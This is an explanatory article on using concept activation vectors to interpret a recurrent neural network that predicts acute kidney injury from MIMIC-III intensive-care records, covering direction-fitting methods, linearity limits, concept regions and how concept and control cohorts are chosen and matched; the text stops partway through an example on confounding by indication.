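# Testing clinical time-series models with concept activation vectors

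## Clinical prediction models and their internal activations

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of a future event, such as sepsis, kidney injury or death, from a patient's record. Many recent models are neural networks, in which training adjusts a very large number of constants until the outputs fit the outcomes of past patients. To get from the record to the probability, the network computes several intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. Engineers do not assign meanings to these numbers, and a doctor would not recognize anything in them. A concept activation vector (CAV) relates them to clinical concepts. It is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers find by comparing patients who show a concept, such as infection, with patients who do not.

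Researchers first devised the method for image classifiers. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) applied it to hospital data, which change from hour to hour. The paper's model predicts acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors grade in stages 1 to 3. The main sign is a rise in blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. AKI affects roughly 10 to 20% of adults in hospital and more than half of patients in intensive care, according to *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

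### A patient record as a series of hours

The records come from MIMIC-III, a de-identified database of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Nurses checked vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure about once an hour, while laboratory results, drug orders and procedures entered the record whenever they occurred (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The median hospital stay was 6.9 days, or about 165 hours.

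Mincu and colleagues cut each record into one-hour steps and took the median when a quantity had several readings within an hour. Each step became a list of 70,770 numbers, made up of 32,170 continuous variables, such as a creatinine level, and 38,600 binary ones, such as whether the patient had an order for a given drug. Each continuous variable is paired with a binary one that marks whether anyone measured it in that hour, so "creatinine was measured" and "creatinine was high" are separate inputs. Because doctors order tests for a reason, the network can use the fact that a test was ordered as well as its result. The inputs did not include free-text notes. Nearly all of the list is empty at any given hour. Johnson and colleagues report a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission, or about thirty entries an hour over a stay of median length.

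Mincu and colleagues report 47,296 patients after removing everyone under 18, but that figure may be a count of admissions. Johnson and colleagues count only 38,597 distinct adults in the whole database, with 49,785 hospital admissions between them. Adding the 7,870 newborns still gives fewer than 47,296 people. If the random split into training data (80%), validation data (10%) and test data (10%) was also made by admission, the same person could appear in more than one of these sets.

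### The internal state and the activation vector

A recurrent neural network processes such a record one hour at a time. It maintains a state, a list of numbers that carries over from each hour to the next. At hour $t$ the network combines the old state $s_{t-1}$ with the new input $x_t$ to compute a new state:

$$s_t = g(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $g$ is the same at every hour. A final layer converts the state into a number between 0 and 1, which is the predicted risk at that hour. A creatinine result from Monday can therefore affect the predicted risk on Wednesday, even though it is no longer in the input, if the updates in between preserved some trace of it.

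In the AKI model, two preliminary layers compress the 70,770 inputs to 400 numbers. Three recurrent layers follow, stacked on one another, with 200 units each: the first takes the compressed input, and each of the others takes the current state of the layer below. Every patient therefore has, at every hour, three lists of 200 numbers. Each of these lists is an activation vector, written $a_{t,l}$ for layer $l$ at hour $t$. If $x_{1:t}$ denotes the patient's record from the first hour up to hour $t$, and $f_l$ denotes the computation from the record up to layer $l$, then

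$$a_{t,l} = f_l(x_{1:t}), \qquad F_t(x) = h(a_{t,l})$$

where $F_t(x)$ is the predicted risk at hour $t$ and $h$ stands for all the computation that remains between layer $l$ and the output. This splits the model in two at a chosen layer. One can ask what the lower part has put into the activation vector, and one can ask how the upper part responds when that vector changes. The notation is slightly too neat for the lower layers, because the recurrent layers above them also carry states of their own from the previous hour. For those layers $h$ has to take the earlier states as given.

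An activation vector at hour $t$ depends on all the patient's data up to that hour. Two patients with identical readings at noon can have quite different activation vectors if their morning readings differed. For this reason, adapting the method from photographs to patient records required changing more than the data. An analyst who wants the activations for "infection" has to choose hours as well as patients.

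### How well the model predicts

At each hour, the model estimates the probability that AKI of any stage will occur within the next 48 hours. Mincu and colleagues report two measures of its performance on the test set, one of which is the ROC AUC (AUROC in their paper), at 0.798. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen hour that was followed by AKI within 48 hours than to a randomly chosen hour that was not. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

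The other reported score, 0.491, is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that set off an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, and the AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Guessing scores the share of positive cases in the data rather than 0.5, and for a rare event that share is close to zero.

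The same model can have a high ROC AUC and a low AUPRC. When Lee and colleagues tested several networks on patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor database, AKI occurred in only 4.9% of admissions. Their best model at a 48-hour horizon, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), had a ROC AUC of 0.900 and an AUPRC of 0.244. Their recurrent network scored 0.851 and 0.143. The 2020 model has a lower ROC AUC and a higher AUPRC than these models, but Lee and colleagues selected their patients by different rules, so the scores are little help in deciding which model is better. They do show that the 2020 model predicts AKI moderately well by present standards. It still makes mistakes, and a concept direction describes whatever the network computes, including those mistakes.

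The 2020 study reports some details of its model inconsistently. The supplement gives the AUPRC for the 48-hour task as 44.6% instead of 0.491, and the separate figures for women (0.595) and men (0.581) are higher than either. The figures may come from different training runs. The main text also refers to LSTM cells and the supplement to GRU cells. Both are standard designs for the update function $g$, but an LSTM carries two lists of numbers forward and a GRU carries one. Anyone repeating the work would need to know which network supplied the activations and, if it was an LSTM, which list they came from.

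### Why a ranking of inputs is not enough

The usual way to explain a prediction is to rank the inputs by importance. Mincu and colleagues did this with two techniques. Occlusion replaces one input with a neutral value and measures how much the predicted risk changes. The gradient method measures how fast the predicted risk changes when an input changes slightly. When the scores were averaged over patients and hours, occlusion ranked a warming blanket highest, followed by two entries about the supply of nitric oxide gas. The gradient method ranked a prescription for a vitamin supplement highest. Serum creatinine was in the top fifteen of both lists, which is reassuring but not informative, because creatinine is used to define AKI.

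A doctor may want to know whether the model responds to infection, a known cause of kidney injury. No single input represents infection. It appears over several hours as a faster pulse, faster breathing, a fever, a changed blood count and an order for antibiotics, and a network could respond strongly to the combination even if each input ranks low by itself. The gradient method does rank two antibiotics among the top fifteen inputs, but the network could be responding to the drugs rather than the infection, since some antibiotics damage the kidneys.

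Rankings for a single patient have the same problem. At the hour one patient received antibiotics, the gradient method's top ten included the antibiotic vancomycin, heart rate and breathing rate. A doctor could infer infection from these three, but the list also included a sedative, two laxatives and a sugar solution, and none of the three appeared in the occlusion list for the same hour. A ranking also covers only the model's inputs. Mincu and colleagues wanted to test whether the patient's sex affected the model, but sex was not an input. They do not argue for abandoning rankings. Once a concept seems to matter, a ranking can help show which measurements lie behind it.

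### Testing with concept activation vectors

The alternative comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). Its example is a network that recognises zebras in photographs. The inputs are pixels, and a list of important pixels does not show whether stripes affect the network's prediction. So the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and runs both through the network. Each photograph yields an activation vector at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.

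A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and classifies the input as "striped" if the total exceeds a cut-off. This divides the space of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

For each photograph of a zebra, the analyst then tests whether moving the activations at that layer slightly in the striped direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would. A score of 0.9 means that the output would rise for nine zebra photographs in ten. The score does not depend on the size of the rise.

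None of this requires retraining the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one the network learned to label. Kim and colleagues found that thirty photographs from an image search were enough for some concepts. They also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the TCAV scores for mild cases were relatively high for a type of lesion that doctors associate with the moderate grade. The doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the model to give that lesion less weight in mild cases, a suggestion that a ranking of pixels would have been unlikely to prompt.

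Kim and colleagues also tested the older kind of explanation, maps of the pixels that matter to a model. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, so that a network could rely on the picture or the caption, and determined which it used by testing it on pictures without captions. Fifty online workers then looked at the maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. The workers' ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This shows that a person can feel sure of an explanation and still misread the model, but the result does not carry over directly to doctors reading a list of laboratory tests, because the workers were lay people looking at two types of map.

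### Encoding, presence and influence

Mincu and colleagues divide the use of a concept direction into three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A model encodes a concept if a linear classifier can separate the activations of concept patients from those of control patients better than chance. One measure of this separation is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of concept examples and the share of control examples that the classifier gets right. Plain accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. With 10 concept examples and 90 controls, a classifier that labels every example "control" has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance level.

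The ROC AUC can also be used to evaluate the linear classifier, but it measures something different from what it did for the AKI model. Here it is the probability that the classifier scores a random concept example higher than a random control example. It does not depend on the cut-off, so a classifier with a badly placed cut-off can have a high ROC AUC but mediocre balanced accuracy. A high ROC AUC for "infection" would mean only that the classifier can use the activations to separate infection examples from controls well, and the model could still predict kidney injury badly.

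Encoding describes groups of examples, so a separate measure is needed to tell whether a concept is present in one patient at a given hour. Presence is measured by how closely the patient's activation vector, or its change over the past several hours, aligns with the concept direction. Plotting this alignment hour by hour gives a curve that a doctor can compare with the course of the illness.

A network may hold information about a concept without using it in its prediction, because later layers can ignore it. A classifier might separate infected from uninfected patients perfectly even though moving any distance along the infection direction leaves the predicted risk unchanged. To test for influence, one calculates how the predicted risk changes with a small step in that direction, as in the zebra example. The step may raise the predicted risk even for a patient who has no infection, because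 influence describes how the model would respond to the change, not whether the patient is infected. Presence and influence are both measured along the direction that the linear classifier supplied, so any error in that direction affects both measurements.

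## How a linear classifier yields a concept direction

Suppose an analyst has chosen a set of hours when patients had an infection and a set of control hours when other patients did not. The analyst then fits a linear classifier with one weight for each unit of a chosen layer.

### Fitting the classifier

As with the striped photographs, the analyst first collects one activation vector per example, here at the chosen hour. Write $a_i$ for the activation vector of example $i$ and $y_i$ for its label, which is 1 for a concept example and 0 for a control. Logistic regression models the probability that an example belongs to the concept set as

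$$p_i = \sigma(b + w \cdot a_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, 200 of them in the AKI model, and $b$ is a constant. The weighted total is $w \cdot a_i$, and $\sigma$ converts it, once $b$ is added, into a number between 0 and 1. Mincu and colleagues name logistic regression as an example of a suitable classifier, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, use this model for their mathematical analysis of the method. The fit chooses $w$ and $b$ to maximise

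$$\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] \; - \; \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is high when the classifier assigns probabilities near 1 to concept examples and near 0 to controls. The last term, known as regularisation, penalises large weights, and the analyst sets its strength $\lambda$.

Concept sets are small, so the fit needs the penalty to have a single best $w$. Mincu and colleagues, for example, built their AKI direction from 161 hospital stays. When a layer has more units than there are examples, some flat boundary almost always separates the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the sum then has no maximum, because doubling $w$ and $b$ always improves the fit by pushing every probability closer to 0 or 1 while leaving the boundary where it was.

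The boundary consists of the points where $b + w \cdot a = 0$. Moving along it does not change $w \cdot a$, which means that $w$ is at right angles to it. Dividing by the length of $w$ gives the concept activation vector:

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Because the concept examples have the label 1, $v$ points to their side of the boundary. If the software gave them the label 0 instead, the analyst must reverse the sign of $v$, or every later result about raising and lowering the predicted risk will be backwards. The analyst then repeats the fit at each layer, which gives the AKI model three infection directions, each of which depends on the controls as much as on the infected patients.

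### Other ways to compute the direction

The original software for the method uses a support vector machine by default. With labels $t_i$ of $+1$ for concept examples and $-1$ for controls, it minimises the average of $\max(0,\, 1 - t_i(w \cdot a_i + b))$ plus a penalty on the weights. Examples well on their own side of the boundary contribute zero, so the direction depends only on the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors. Ridge regression instead treats the labels as numbers to predict. It minimises the average of $(t_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2$ plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, and every example affects the direction.

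All three methods predict the label from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a method called PatternCAV, which works in reverse and predicts the activations from the label. It fits a separate regression for each unit, and the slopes of these regressions make up the direction. With labels of 0 and 1, the best prediction for each group is the group's mean, so the slope is the difference between the two means. If $\bar a_c$ is the mean activation vector of the concept set and $\bar a_r$ that of the control set, then

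$$v_{\text{pattern}} \propto \bar a_c - \bar a_r$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a positive factor". PatternCAV for a yes-or-no concept is thus simply the difference of means.

FastCAV, which Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, introduced to save computing time, takes the mean of all the examples together and points from there to the concept mean. With $n_c$ concept examples and $n_r$ controls,

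$$\bar a_c - \frac{n_c \bar a_c + n_r \bar a_r}{n_c + n_r} = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,(\bar a_c - \bar a_r)$$

The fraction on the right is positive, so it disappears when the analyst scales the vector to length one. FastCAV and PatternCAV therefore give the same direction. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) points this out and notes that the fraction is one half when the groups are the same size.

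They also showed that ridge regression approaches this direction as its penalty grows. The reason is visible in the solution. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups, which records how much each unit varies and how strongly each pair of units varies together, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Then

$$w_{\text{ridge}} \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1}(\bar a_c - \bar a_r)$$

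If $\lambda$ is very large, $S$ is negligible compared with $\lambda I$, so the inverse only divides the difference of means by a constant and leaves its direction unchanged. If $\lambda$ is zero, the formula becomes $S^{-1}(\bar a_c - \bar a_r)$, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. This is the best separating direction when both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The penalty strength $\lambda$ therefore determines where the result falls between these two directions.

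### A two-dimensional example

A simple example is a layer with two units, where the control examples have a mean of $(1,1)$ and the concept examples have a mean of $(3,2)$. Within each group, both units have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. Both units might respond to how ill the patient is in general, and infection might raise each one further.

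The difference of means is $(2,1)$: the concept raises the first unit by 2 and the second by 1. The best linear classifier is

$$S^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1.1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

It points along $(1.1, -0.8)$, so it gives the second unit a negative weight although the concept raises that unit. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is

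$$\frac{2 \times 1.1 + 1 \times (-0.8)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{1.85}} \approx 0.46$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

The negative weight helps classification because subtracting the second unit removes most of the variation the two units share and leaves the part that distinguishes the groups. For example, a patient with activations of $(3,3)$ scores even higher than the average concept patient with the difference of means, because both units are high. But in a concept patient, the first unit should exceed the second by about 1. Here the two are equal, as they would be in a severely ill control patient, so the best classifier correctly rates this patient as more likely to be a control.

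The table gives the direction for several ridge penalties. The accuracies are calculated assuming normal distributions, groups of equal size and a cut-off halfway between the group means.

| Method | Direction (length one) | Cosine with the difference of means | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier ($\lambda = 0$) | (0.81, −0.59) | 0.46 | 91% |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.88, −0.47) | 0.58 | 90% |
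| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.8$ | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.89 | 84% |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10$ | (0.92, 0.40) | 0.999 | 81% |
| Difference of means | (0.89, 0.45) | 1 | 80% |

The second weight crosses zero at $\lambda = 0.8$ and is positive with any stronger penalty. Two analysts with the same patients and network could therefore get opposite signs for this weight because their software had different default settings.

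### Separating the groups and following the change

Pahde and colleagues object to classifier directions because a classifier gives weight to any unit that helps separate the groups, including one that only tracks unrelated variation. An analyst who wants to know how infection affects the predicted risk needs the direction in which infection changes the activations. In one of their two-dimensional simulations, the concept changes only the first unit, while noise unrelated to the concept affects both. The classifier still gives the second unit a weight because that unit helps cancel the noise in the first.

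The error can reverse a conclusion about influence. Suppose the predicted risk in the example above depends only on the second unit and rises with it. The concept raises the second unit, so it raises the predicted risk. A small step along the difference of means correctly shows this increase, but a step along the classifier's direction lowers the second unit and therefore the predicted risk. An analyst using the classifier's direction would wrongly report that infection makes the model predict a lower risk of kidney injury, even though the classifier is 91% accurate.

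Differences in scale between units add to the problem. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one unit's activations by a factor makes unpenalized logistic regression divide that unit's weight by the same factor. The classifier makes the same decisions, but the unit's weight has been divided by the factor when the concept's effect on the unit has been multiplied by it. If the second unit in the example were on a scale ten times larger, the cosine would fall from 0.46 to 0.12. In the paper's tests, bringing all units to a common scale before the fit moved classifier directions closer to the true one, but the difference of means was still closer.

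To test how much this matters in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed cases where they knew the true direction. They added a concept to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of children's hands, and compared each image's activations with and without it. They also used computer-drawn birds with interchangeable parts. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and in all three sets of images, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's direction was. The support vector machine separated the groups better, as expected from the two-dimensional example.

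The birds also provided a test of how well each method detects a concept's influence. Each species had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and all its other parts were random, so the networks had to rely on the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In two of the three networks, the difference of means gave a score as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifier directions gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third network, every method reached the maximum distance.

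Schmalwasser and colleagues found evidence that the two kinds of direction often differ less than in the example. They compared FastCAV with a support vector machine on large image networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each direction. In the seven networks where both methods finished, the average cosine was between 0.81 and 0.90, and the accuracies differed by at most three percentage points. On a chest X-ray network, FastCAV was 72% accurate and the support vector machine 71%. But these image networks have between 140,000 and 900,000 activations per layer on average, and the weights are fitted to only 120 examples. With so few examples, no method can estimate the correlations between units well enough to make much use of them. A classifier can make more use of correlations in a 200-unit layer with several hundred examples, so an analyst of the AKI model can't assume that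 the cosine would be as high.

The same shortage of examples can make the classifier that is best in theory perform poorly in practice. Fisher's discriminant requires an estimate of $S$, which has 20,100 distinct entries for 200 units and billions for a large image network. When the correlations can't be estimated well, ignoring them is often safer. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Fisher's discriminant was only 63% accurate on one network where FastCAV reached 97%, although it did better than FastCAV on another, at 89% against 83%.

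The difference of means also has a weakness when the examples are patients. Pahde and colleagues show that variation independent of the concept does not affect it on average, but infected patients differ from uninfected ones in many ways that are not independent of infection. They may be older, or more of them may be on a ventilator. Any such difference shifts the group means and becomes part of the direction. The researchers could remove a timestamp from a photograph and leave the rest of the image alone, but nobody can remove a patient's infection and leave everything else unchanged. Whether the direction represents the effect of infection therefore depends on how the analyst chose the two groups.

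Pahde and colleagues recommend using a classifier to decide whether an example shows the concept, and the difference of means to test whether the concept influences the output. Mincu and colleagues use a single direction for both. Calculating the difference of means as well would take almost no extra time. If the measured influence had different signs along the two directions, the analyst would know that the result depended on the method and should not report it as a finding about the model.

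### The linearity assumption

Every method so far assumes that a single direction can represent the concept. Under this assumption, concept examples lie further along the direction than controls do, and a step along it represents more of the concept for every patient, wherever the patient's activations start.

The assumption can fail for a concept such as abnormal potassium. The normal range in blood is roughly 3.5 to 5 millimoles per litre, and levels far above or below it can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a doctor might reasonably define "abnormal potassium" to include both high and low levels. Suppose one unit's activation is 0 for normal levels, +2 for high and −2 for low. If half of the concept patients have high levels and half have low ones, their mean activation is 0, the same as the control mean. The difference of means is zero, logistic regression gives the unit no weight, and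 the analyst concludes that the model does not encode abnormal potassium, even though the unit identifies every case.

An uneven mixture is more misleading. Failing kidneys retain potassium, so patients with kidney trouble are more likely to have high levels than low ones. If four in five concept patients have high levels, the direction points towards high potassium. The ROC AUC is then 0.8, and with a cut-off of 1 the balanced accuracy is 90%. Both scores look good, but the analyst has labelled a direction for high potassium "abnormal", and patients with dangerously low potassium score lower on it than healthy ones. An analyst who notices the problem can solve it by splitting the concept into two, one for high levels and one for low.

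Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that there is no general reason to expect a flat boundary to separate examples with a concept from those without it. Their example is a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer has to place the four species so that flat boundaries can separate them, because the output is computed from linear scores. Nothing in its training requires a flat boundary between striped and unstriped animals. If the four species sit at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, no such boundary exists. Similarly, training a model to predict kidney injury without infection labels does not require a flat boundary between patients with and without infection.

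However, the assumption applies to the activations, not the original measurements, and a network can transform its inputs. A unit that responds to any departure from normal potassium would make the concept linear again. A medical example from Crabbé and van der Schaar suggests this can happen. They trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict death from the disease, and treated each of the five grades that doctors assign to these tumours as a separate concept. The network did not receive the grade, only the two scores from which doctors calculate it. A classifier for grade 3 has to separate it from both lower and higher grades, just as a classifier for abnormal potassium has to separate normal values from both low and high ones. Even so, flat boundaries identified each of the five grades with an accuracy of between 90 and 100%.

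### Concept activation regions

For concepts that are not linear, Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which may have curved edges or consist of several separate parts. They begin with a kernel, a function $\kappa(a, a')$ that is large when two activation vectors are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at a point $a$ is its average closeness to the concept examples minus its average closeness to the controls:

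$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{concept}} \kappa(a, a_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{control}} \kappa(a, a_j)$$

with $n$ examples in each set. One can define the region as all the points where the density is positive. In practice Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine with the same kernel, which gives a similar boundary but needs only some of the examples to evaluate it.

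For the even mixture of potassium patients, with $\kappa(a,a') = e^{-(a-a')^2/2}$, the density is about 0.36 at both +2 and −2, and about −0.86 at 0. High and low levels therefore fall inside the region, and normal levels fall outside.

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran one of their tests on electrocardiograms (ECGs). Each example was a single heartbeat of 187 time steps, which the network classified as normal or abnormal. The concepts were four categories of abnormal beat labelled by cardiologists, including premature ventricular beats. For each concept, they fitted a region and a direction to 200 concept beats and 200 control beats, then tested both on held-out beats. The regions were substantially more accurate than the directions, especially in the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the later layers having fewer units, because a flat boundary is harder to find when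 the number of units is not large compared with the number of examples. The AKI model has 200 units per layer and concept sets of a similar size, so a flat boundary may be harder to find there too.

They then calculated a TCAR score, the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept region, and compared it with the true share of examples that show the concept. Across all class-concept pairs, the correlation with the true share was 0.99 for TCAR scores and 0.74 for TCAV scores. These correlations are weaker evidence against TCAV than they appear, because two classes and four concepts give only eight pairs, and in four of them the true share is zero, since a normal beat cannot belong to an abnormal category. More importantly, a TCAV score measures a concept's influence, not how many examples show it, so the score can be high in a class where the concept is rare.

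Regions cannot fully replace directions. A TCAR score would stay the same even if the later layers ignored the concept, and a region does not supply a single direction for the small step that is used to test influence. An analyst could step towards higher concept density instead, but for abnormal potassium that step would point towards higher potassium for some patients and lower potassium for others. A curve of one patient's alignment over time would also have no fixed reference direction.

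## Choosing concept patients and control patients

A direction for infection depends as much on the choice of control patients as on the choice of patients with an infection. The difference of means is $\bar a_c - \bar a_r$, so replacing the control patients changes the direction even if the concept patients and the network stay the same.

In the two-unit example above, infected patients had mean activations of $(3,2)$ and controls had $(1,1)$, which gave the direction $(2,1)$. If the analyst instead takes the controls from patients in shock, whose mean is $(2,3)$, the direction becomes $(1,-1)$. If the predicted risk rises with the second unit, infection raises the risk when the controls are ordinary patients and lowers it when they are patients in shock. Both results are correct, but readers can't interpret either without knowing who the controls were.

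### The four cohorts

Mincu and colleagues selected hospital admissions by rules applied to the recorded events. They did not review each patient's chart.

| Concept | Concept group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| AKI | Normal kidney function, then AKI of stage 2 later in the same admission | No AKI during the admission, and at least one normal creatinine result |
| NSAIDs | Normal kidney function, then an NSAID, then AKI of any stage | Normal kidney function, then AKI of any stage, with no NSAID before it |
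| Antibiotics | Normal kidney function, then an antimicrobial drug, then AKI of any stage | Normal kidney function, then AKI of any stage, with no such drug before it |
| Sex | Women whose admission led to AKI | Men whose admission led to AKI |

The AKI concept is deliberately the same as the network's training target. The network's activations should therefore separate concept patients from controls, and moving the activations along the concept direction should raise the predicted risk. If either test failed, the fault would probably lie in the method. Passing both is little evidence that the method works for concepts the network wasn't trained to predict. Each concept patient's time window ends at the hour of stage 2 AKI. Controls have no such hour, so the analysts chose one at random for each of them.

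NSAIDs are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, painkillers such as naproxen that can harm the kidneys. The list of NSAIDs follows a classification by the US Food and Drug Administration, plus two older drugs that are no longer on it. It leaves out aspirin because including it would have required dose calculations. Some controls may therefore have taken high doses of aspirin. The rule for the concept group does not require the drug to have caused the kidney injury, and the database does not record the cause. A patient who took naproxen and then suffered kidney injury from an unrelated operation belongs in the concept group.

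The antibiotics concept is a proxy for bacterial infection, which is a proxy for sepsis, a known cause of AKI. The concept covers 18 antimicrobial drugs according to the main text, but the supplement lists 36. The supplement's list includes tuberculosis drugs and also cefazolin, which surgeons routinely give before an operation to prevent infection, so a patient can meet the rule without ever having been infected.

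The sex concept tests for possible unfairness, because an earlier study found that the same model design performed worse for women. Neither men nor women are a control group in the usual sense, and swapping them only reverses the concept activation vector. Sex was not an input, but a network could infer it from measurements that differ between men and women, such as haemoglobin. Here, the classifier separated the two groups no better than chance.

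The groups were small, with 81 concept and 80 control admissions for AKI and 65 of each for NSAIDs. The paper names the validation set as their source in two places and the training set in another. If they came from the training set, the network may have fit these patients too closely, and its activations may separate concept patients from controls more cleanly than they would among new patients.

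### Why the NSAID controls also have kidney injury

Suppose that having AKI shifts the mean activation vector by $d_{\text{AKI}}$, that taking an NSAID shifts it by $d_{\text{drug}}$, and that the two shifts add up. Every patient in the NSAID group has both. If a share $q$ of the controls has AKI, then

$$\bar a_c - \bar a_r = d_{\text{drug}} + (1-q)\, d_{\text{AKI}}$$

When all the controls have AKI, $q = 1$ and only the drug's shift remains. If the controls were ordinary patients, of whom one in five had AKI ($q = 0.2$), the direction would contain 80% of the AKI shift. That shift is probably much larger than the drug's, because the network is trained to predict AKI. The direction labelled "NSAIDs" would then mostly represent AKI, and the predicted risk would rise along it even if the network made no use of NSAID data.

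Mincu and colleagues give this reason for their rule, and mention that one could instead keep the share of patients with AKI equal in the two groups. That would include patients who took the drug and were not harmed.

However, requiring AKI in every patient can introduce what epidemiologists call collider bias. Suppose that 30% of patients have an infection, whether or not they take an NSAID, and that the risk of AKI is 5% for patients with neither an infection nor an NSAID, 30% for those with one of the two and 50% for those with both. Among the patients who develop AKI, 42% of those who took an NSAID are infected, compared with 72% of those who did not. This is because the controls must have developed AKI for some other reason, and infection is a common one. The NSAID direction would therefore point away from infection, even though the drug has no connection with infection in this example.

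The direction thus represents NSAIDs in contrast to the other causes of AKI, as Mincu and colleagues also describe it. If a step along it barely changed the predicted risk, the network might still treat NSAIDs as dangerous, but no more dangerous than the other causes.

### Matching the groups

Even with suitable rules, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the concept. For example, patients who receive NSAIDs may be younger, and the direction would then partly represent youth. Mincu and colleagues therefore chose equal numbers of concept and control patients and matched them on age, gender, length of the hospital stay, time from admission to AKI, and whether the patient died in hospital. For controls without AKI, they used the time from admission to the randomly chosen hour.

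They standardised each variable with its mean and standard deviation in the training data. The distance between concept patient $i$ and candidate control $j$ is the sum of the absolute differences, known as the L1 distance:

$$D(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{|x_{ik} - x_{jk}|}{s_k}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is patient $i$'s value on variable $k$, and $s_k$ is that variable's standard deviation. The mean cancels in the subtraction. The aim is to give each concept patient a different control while minimizing the total distance.

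An example with two variables shows why this differs from giving each patient the nearest control. In it, the standard deviation is 15 years for age and 50 hours for the time to AKI. Concept patient A is 70 and concept patient B is 55, and both developed AKI after 60 hours. There are three candidate controls.

| Candidate | Age | Hours to AKI | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
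| X | 64 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Y | 76 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Z | 46 | 110 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

X is the nearest candidate for both patients. If A takes X, B's best remaining choice is Z, and the total distance is 2.0. If B takes X, A can take Y, and the total is 1.4.

The Munkres algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every combination. It first subtracts the smallest distance in each patient's list from every distance in that list, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 2.2)$ for A and $(0, 1.2, 1.0)$ for B. Both lists have a zero for X, so X is the closest candidate to both patients. The algorithm then resolves the conflict with the change that adds the least distance. Moving A to its second-closest candidate adds 0.4, and moving B to its second-closest adds 1.0, so A moves. With 81 patients and hundreds of candidates, the algorithm repeats such steps until every patient has a different control.

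The classifier is trained on the two groups, without information about which patients were paired. In the example, the concept patients have a mean age of 62.5 years and a mean time to AKI of 60 hours. The best controls, X and Y, have means of 70 years and 70 hours, while X and Z would have had means of 55 years and 85 hours. Choosing X and Y reduces the difference in mean time from 25 to 10 hours, but the controls are 7.5 years older on average than the concept patients. An analyst should therefore report the characteristics of both groups after matching, which Mincu and colleagues do not do.

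Standardising also gives some variables more weight than others. If half the patients are women, the standard deviation of gender is 0.5 and a mismatch adds 2 to the distance. If one patient in ten dies, the standard deviation of death is 0.3 and a mismatch adds 3.3, as much as an age difference of 50 years in the example. For the sex concept, gender has no effect on the matching because every pair differs on it by the same amount.

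Matching on death is questionable because death happens after the hours that the classifier uses. AKI makes death more likely, so matching the AKI group's death rate requires an unusually high share of controls who died of something else. This may help by removing general severity of illness from the direction, but it may also remove part of what distinguishes patients with failing kidneys.

### Antibiotics and confounding by indication

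Consider two 70-year-old women who each stayed in hospital for ten days, developed AKI on the fourth day and survived. Their distance is zero, so they are a perfect match. But one had an infected gallbladder, with a fever and low blood pressure. Her doctors ordered blood tests every few hours and started vancomycin. The other developed AKI after a planned heart operation and was otherwise stable.

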